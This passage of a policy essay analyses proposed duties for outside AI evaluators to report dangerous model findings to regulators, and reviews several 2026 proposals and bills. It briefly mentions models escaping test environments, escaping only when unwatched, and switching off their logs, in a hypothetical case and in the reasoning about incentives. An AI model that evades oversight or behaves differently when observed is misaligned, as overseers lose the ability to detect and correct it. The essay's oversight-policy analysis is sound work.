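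Even compulsory evaluation doesn't guarantee openness. Larkmoor could provide the minimum access and tell its staff to volunteer nothing, much as opponents of noisy withdrawal expected executives to keep lawyers out of meetings. But developers need evaluators to understand their models, and customers may distrust a company that gives evaluators little access. One way to test whether these incentives are strong enough to keep developers open would be to compare how evaluators' access changes after a duty takes effect in one place with how it changes over the same period in a place without one.

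*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the FRONTIER Act, raises a related danger. If developers must report every escape from a test environment, they might train models not to escape, or to escape only when nobody is watching. Either would reduce the number of reports. Evaluators can guard against this by keeping their tests secret and changing them often. Brundage and colleagues also want companies to promise not to train models on evaluators' test material. These precautions make it harder to train models for the tests but don't rule it out.

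### Floods, leaks and the shortage of evaluators

A reporting duty is unlikely to produce a large number of reports while so few companies build the most advanced models. Khan counts roughly five such developers in the United States. If each released four major models a year and three evaluators tested each model, there would be 60 evaluations a year. Even if every evaluation produced a report, the regulator would receive about five a month, compared with the more than 70,000 suspicious activity reports that Britain's National Crime Agency receives. But each AI report would take much longer to check, so 60 a year could still overwhelm a small office. The number would also grow if the law covered minor updates or many more developers.

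Leaks are a more serious worry. A report that a model can help with a biological weapon might reveal the missing steps, and a report about a cyberattack might reveal a weakness that nobody has fixed. Secure rooms and short notices reduce this risk. Evaluators already hold the same information, so the duty would add one more place from which it could leak. That justifies limiting the number of recipients, but the regulator should still be told before the public receives the model.

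Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people specialise in evaluating AI systems, with roughly 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. The legal risks of a reporting duty could drive some of them out of the field, and an organisation with 15 staff may not have a lawyer to tell it when it must report. A confidential advice line at the regulator would help small organisations. The shortage of evaluators would also make it harder to suspend one that had broken the rules, because there might be nobody to replace it.

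Khan thinks government evaluators might be quicker to organise and easier to keep independent, since there are so few developers to examine. They would not depend on developers' fees, and their agency could require them to pass on a warning. But the government would have to hire from the same small group of experts, many of whom have worked for the developers, so it would need rules on conflicts of interest.

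### No profession to discipline them

Lawyers can lose their licences and auditors their registration, but no comparable body licenses AI evaluators, and the AI Evaluator Forum's standard is voluntary. Without shared standards, it would be hard for a regulator to show that Penhale should have recognised a danger, or for Penhale to show that it had behaved properly.

Brundage and colleagues propose a body for AI auditors modelled on the PCAOB. It would be a non-profit that could pay more than the government does, but a government would have to approve its standards. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from those who fell short. It could also fine them or refer serious cases for enforcement. It could inspect an audit by giving another auditor the same access and checking whether they reached the same conclusion. To prevent the industry from controlling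 the body, its board would need many members from outside AI and auditing.

Such a body could write detailed rules for a reporting duty and keep them current, which a legislature would find difficult. It could also read evaluators' files for warnings that never reached a board or a regulator, which would give officials evidence that the SEC has never had about lawyers. But unlike the PCAOB, which had an established profession to regulate, a new body for AI would have to help create the profession while regulating it. Its early standards might make one immature method a legal requirement.

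Congress could start with a narrow duty to report repeated, clearly described results, and punish only deliberate concealment, before the whole system is in place. Even without a complete professional code, evaluators can tell that they shouldn't hide a test in which a model repeatedly switched off its log.

### The proposals made in 2026

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues published a plan that would give an audit's full report to the company's board and relevant executives and, "in some cases", to regulators. They don't specify which cases. At the second highest of their four assurance levels, an oversight body would receive unredacted reports, but they consider audits at that level very difficult at present. Sharing a finished report is also slower than sending an urgent warning, and Larkmoor could release its model before Penhale had finished writing.

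Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has come closest to proposing a reporting duty for evaluators. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026) would require examiners to report immediately any imminent risk of severe harm that neither federal standards nor the developer's own framework addresses. Such a report could justify an emergency order halting the model's development or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court could extend it only with substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

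Government employees would conduct all the examinations at first, so the duty would amount to an instruction to officials. Accredited private verifiers might join them later. ARI does not say whether these verifiers would have the same duty, although only they would have clients to lose. It would protect their independence in other ways, by paying them through a regulator-run fund, capping the share of income they could get from one developer, and rotating them. They would get limited liability protection while government examiners checked the same risks, and would lose it once the public depended mainly on their work.

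Penhale's finding would probably not meet ARI's trigger, because the harm might be months away and ARI would require every framework to address models that act against their developers' intentions. If Larkmoor's framework addressed this badly, examiners could criticise it in an ordinary review, but they might have no duty to send an urgent warning.

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, supports annual audits but names no recipient for the auditor's findings. It would also require periodic technical assessments by CAISI-certified organisations. Findings from those assessments would reach the government through CAISI, but the blueprint sets no deadline for urgent warnings. It proposes protecting employees from retaliation but does not mention outside evaluators in that context.

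OpenAI's plan would also require the most capable models to be evaluated by CAISI before release, but CAISI could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan objects that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. She adds that incident reporting needs a defined threshold, a time limit, a named recipient and rules on confidentiality, none of which the plan supplies. By her account, Anthropic published a rival plan eight days later that would let the government block or reverse the release of models that failed its tests. A warning like Penhale's would matter much more under Anthropic's plan, because officials could act on it.

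Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act around the time OpenAI released its blueprint. Khan notes that the draft includes incident reporting and implies about $100 million a year in funding for CAISI. She thinks CAISI would have more trouble paying for experts and classified computers than for running the tests.

Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require developers to report certain near misses, in which only luck or some other outside circumstance prevented serious harm. According to PYMNTS, developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous incidents, including a model's attempts to evade human oversight. The department would have to inform Congress of the gravest threats within 48 hours. The bill fits what Penhale found better than a rule that covered only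 deaths or damage. Penhale's message of 5 May might even start Larkmoor's seven days, making the report due by 12 May. But Larkmoor would write that report, and it has already decided that 20 clean runs are enough.
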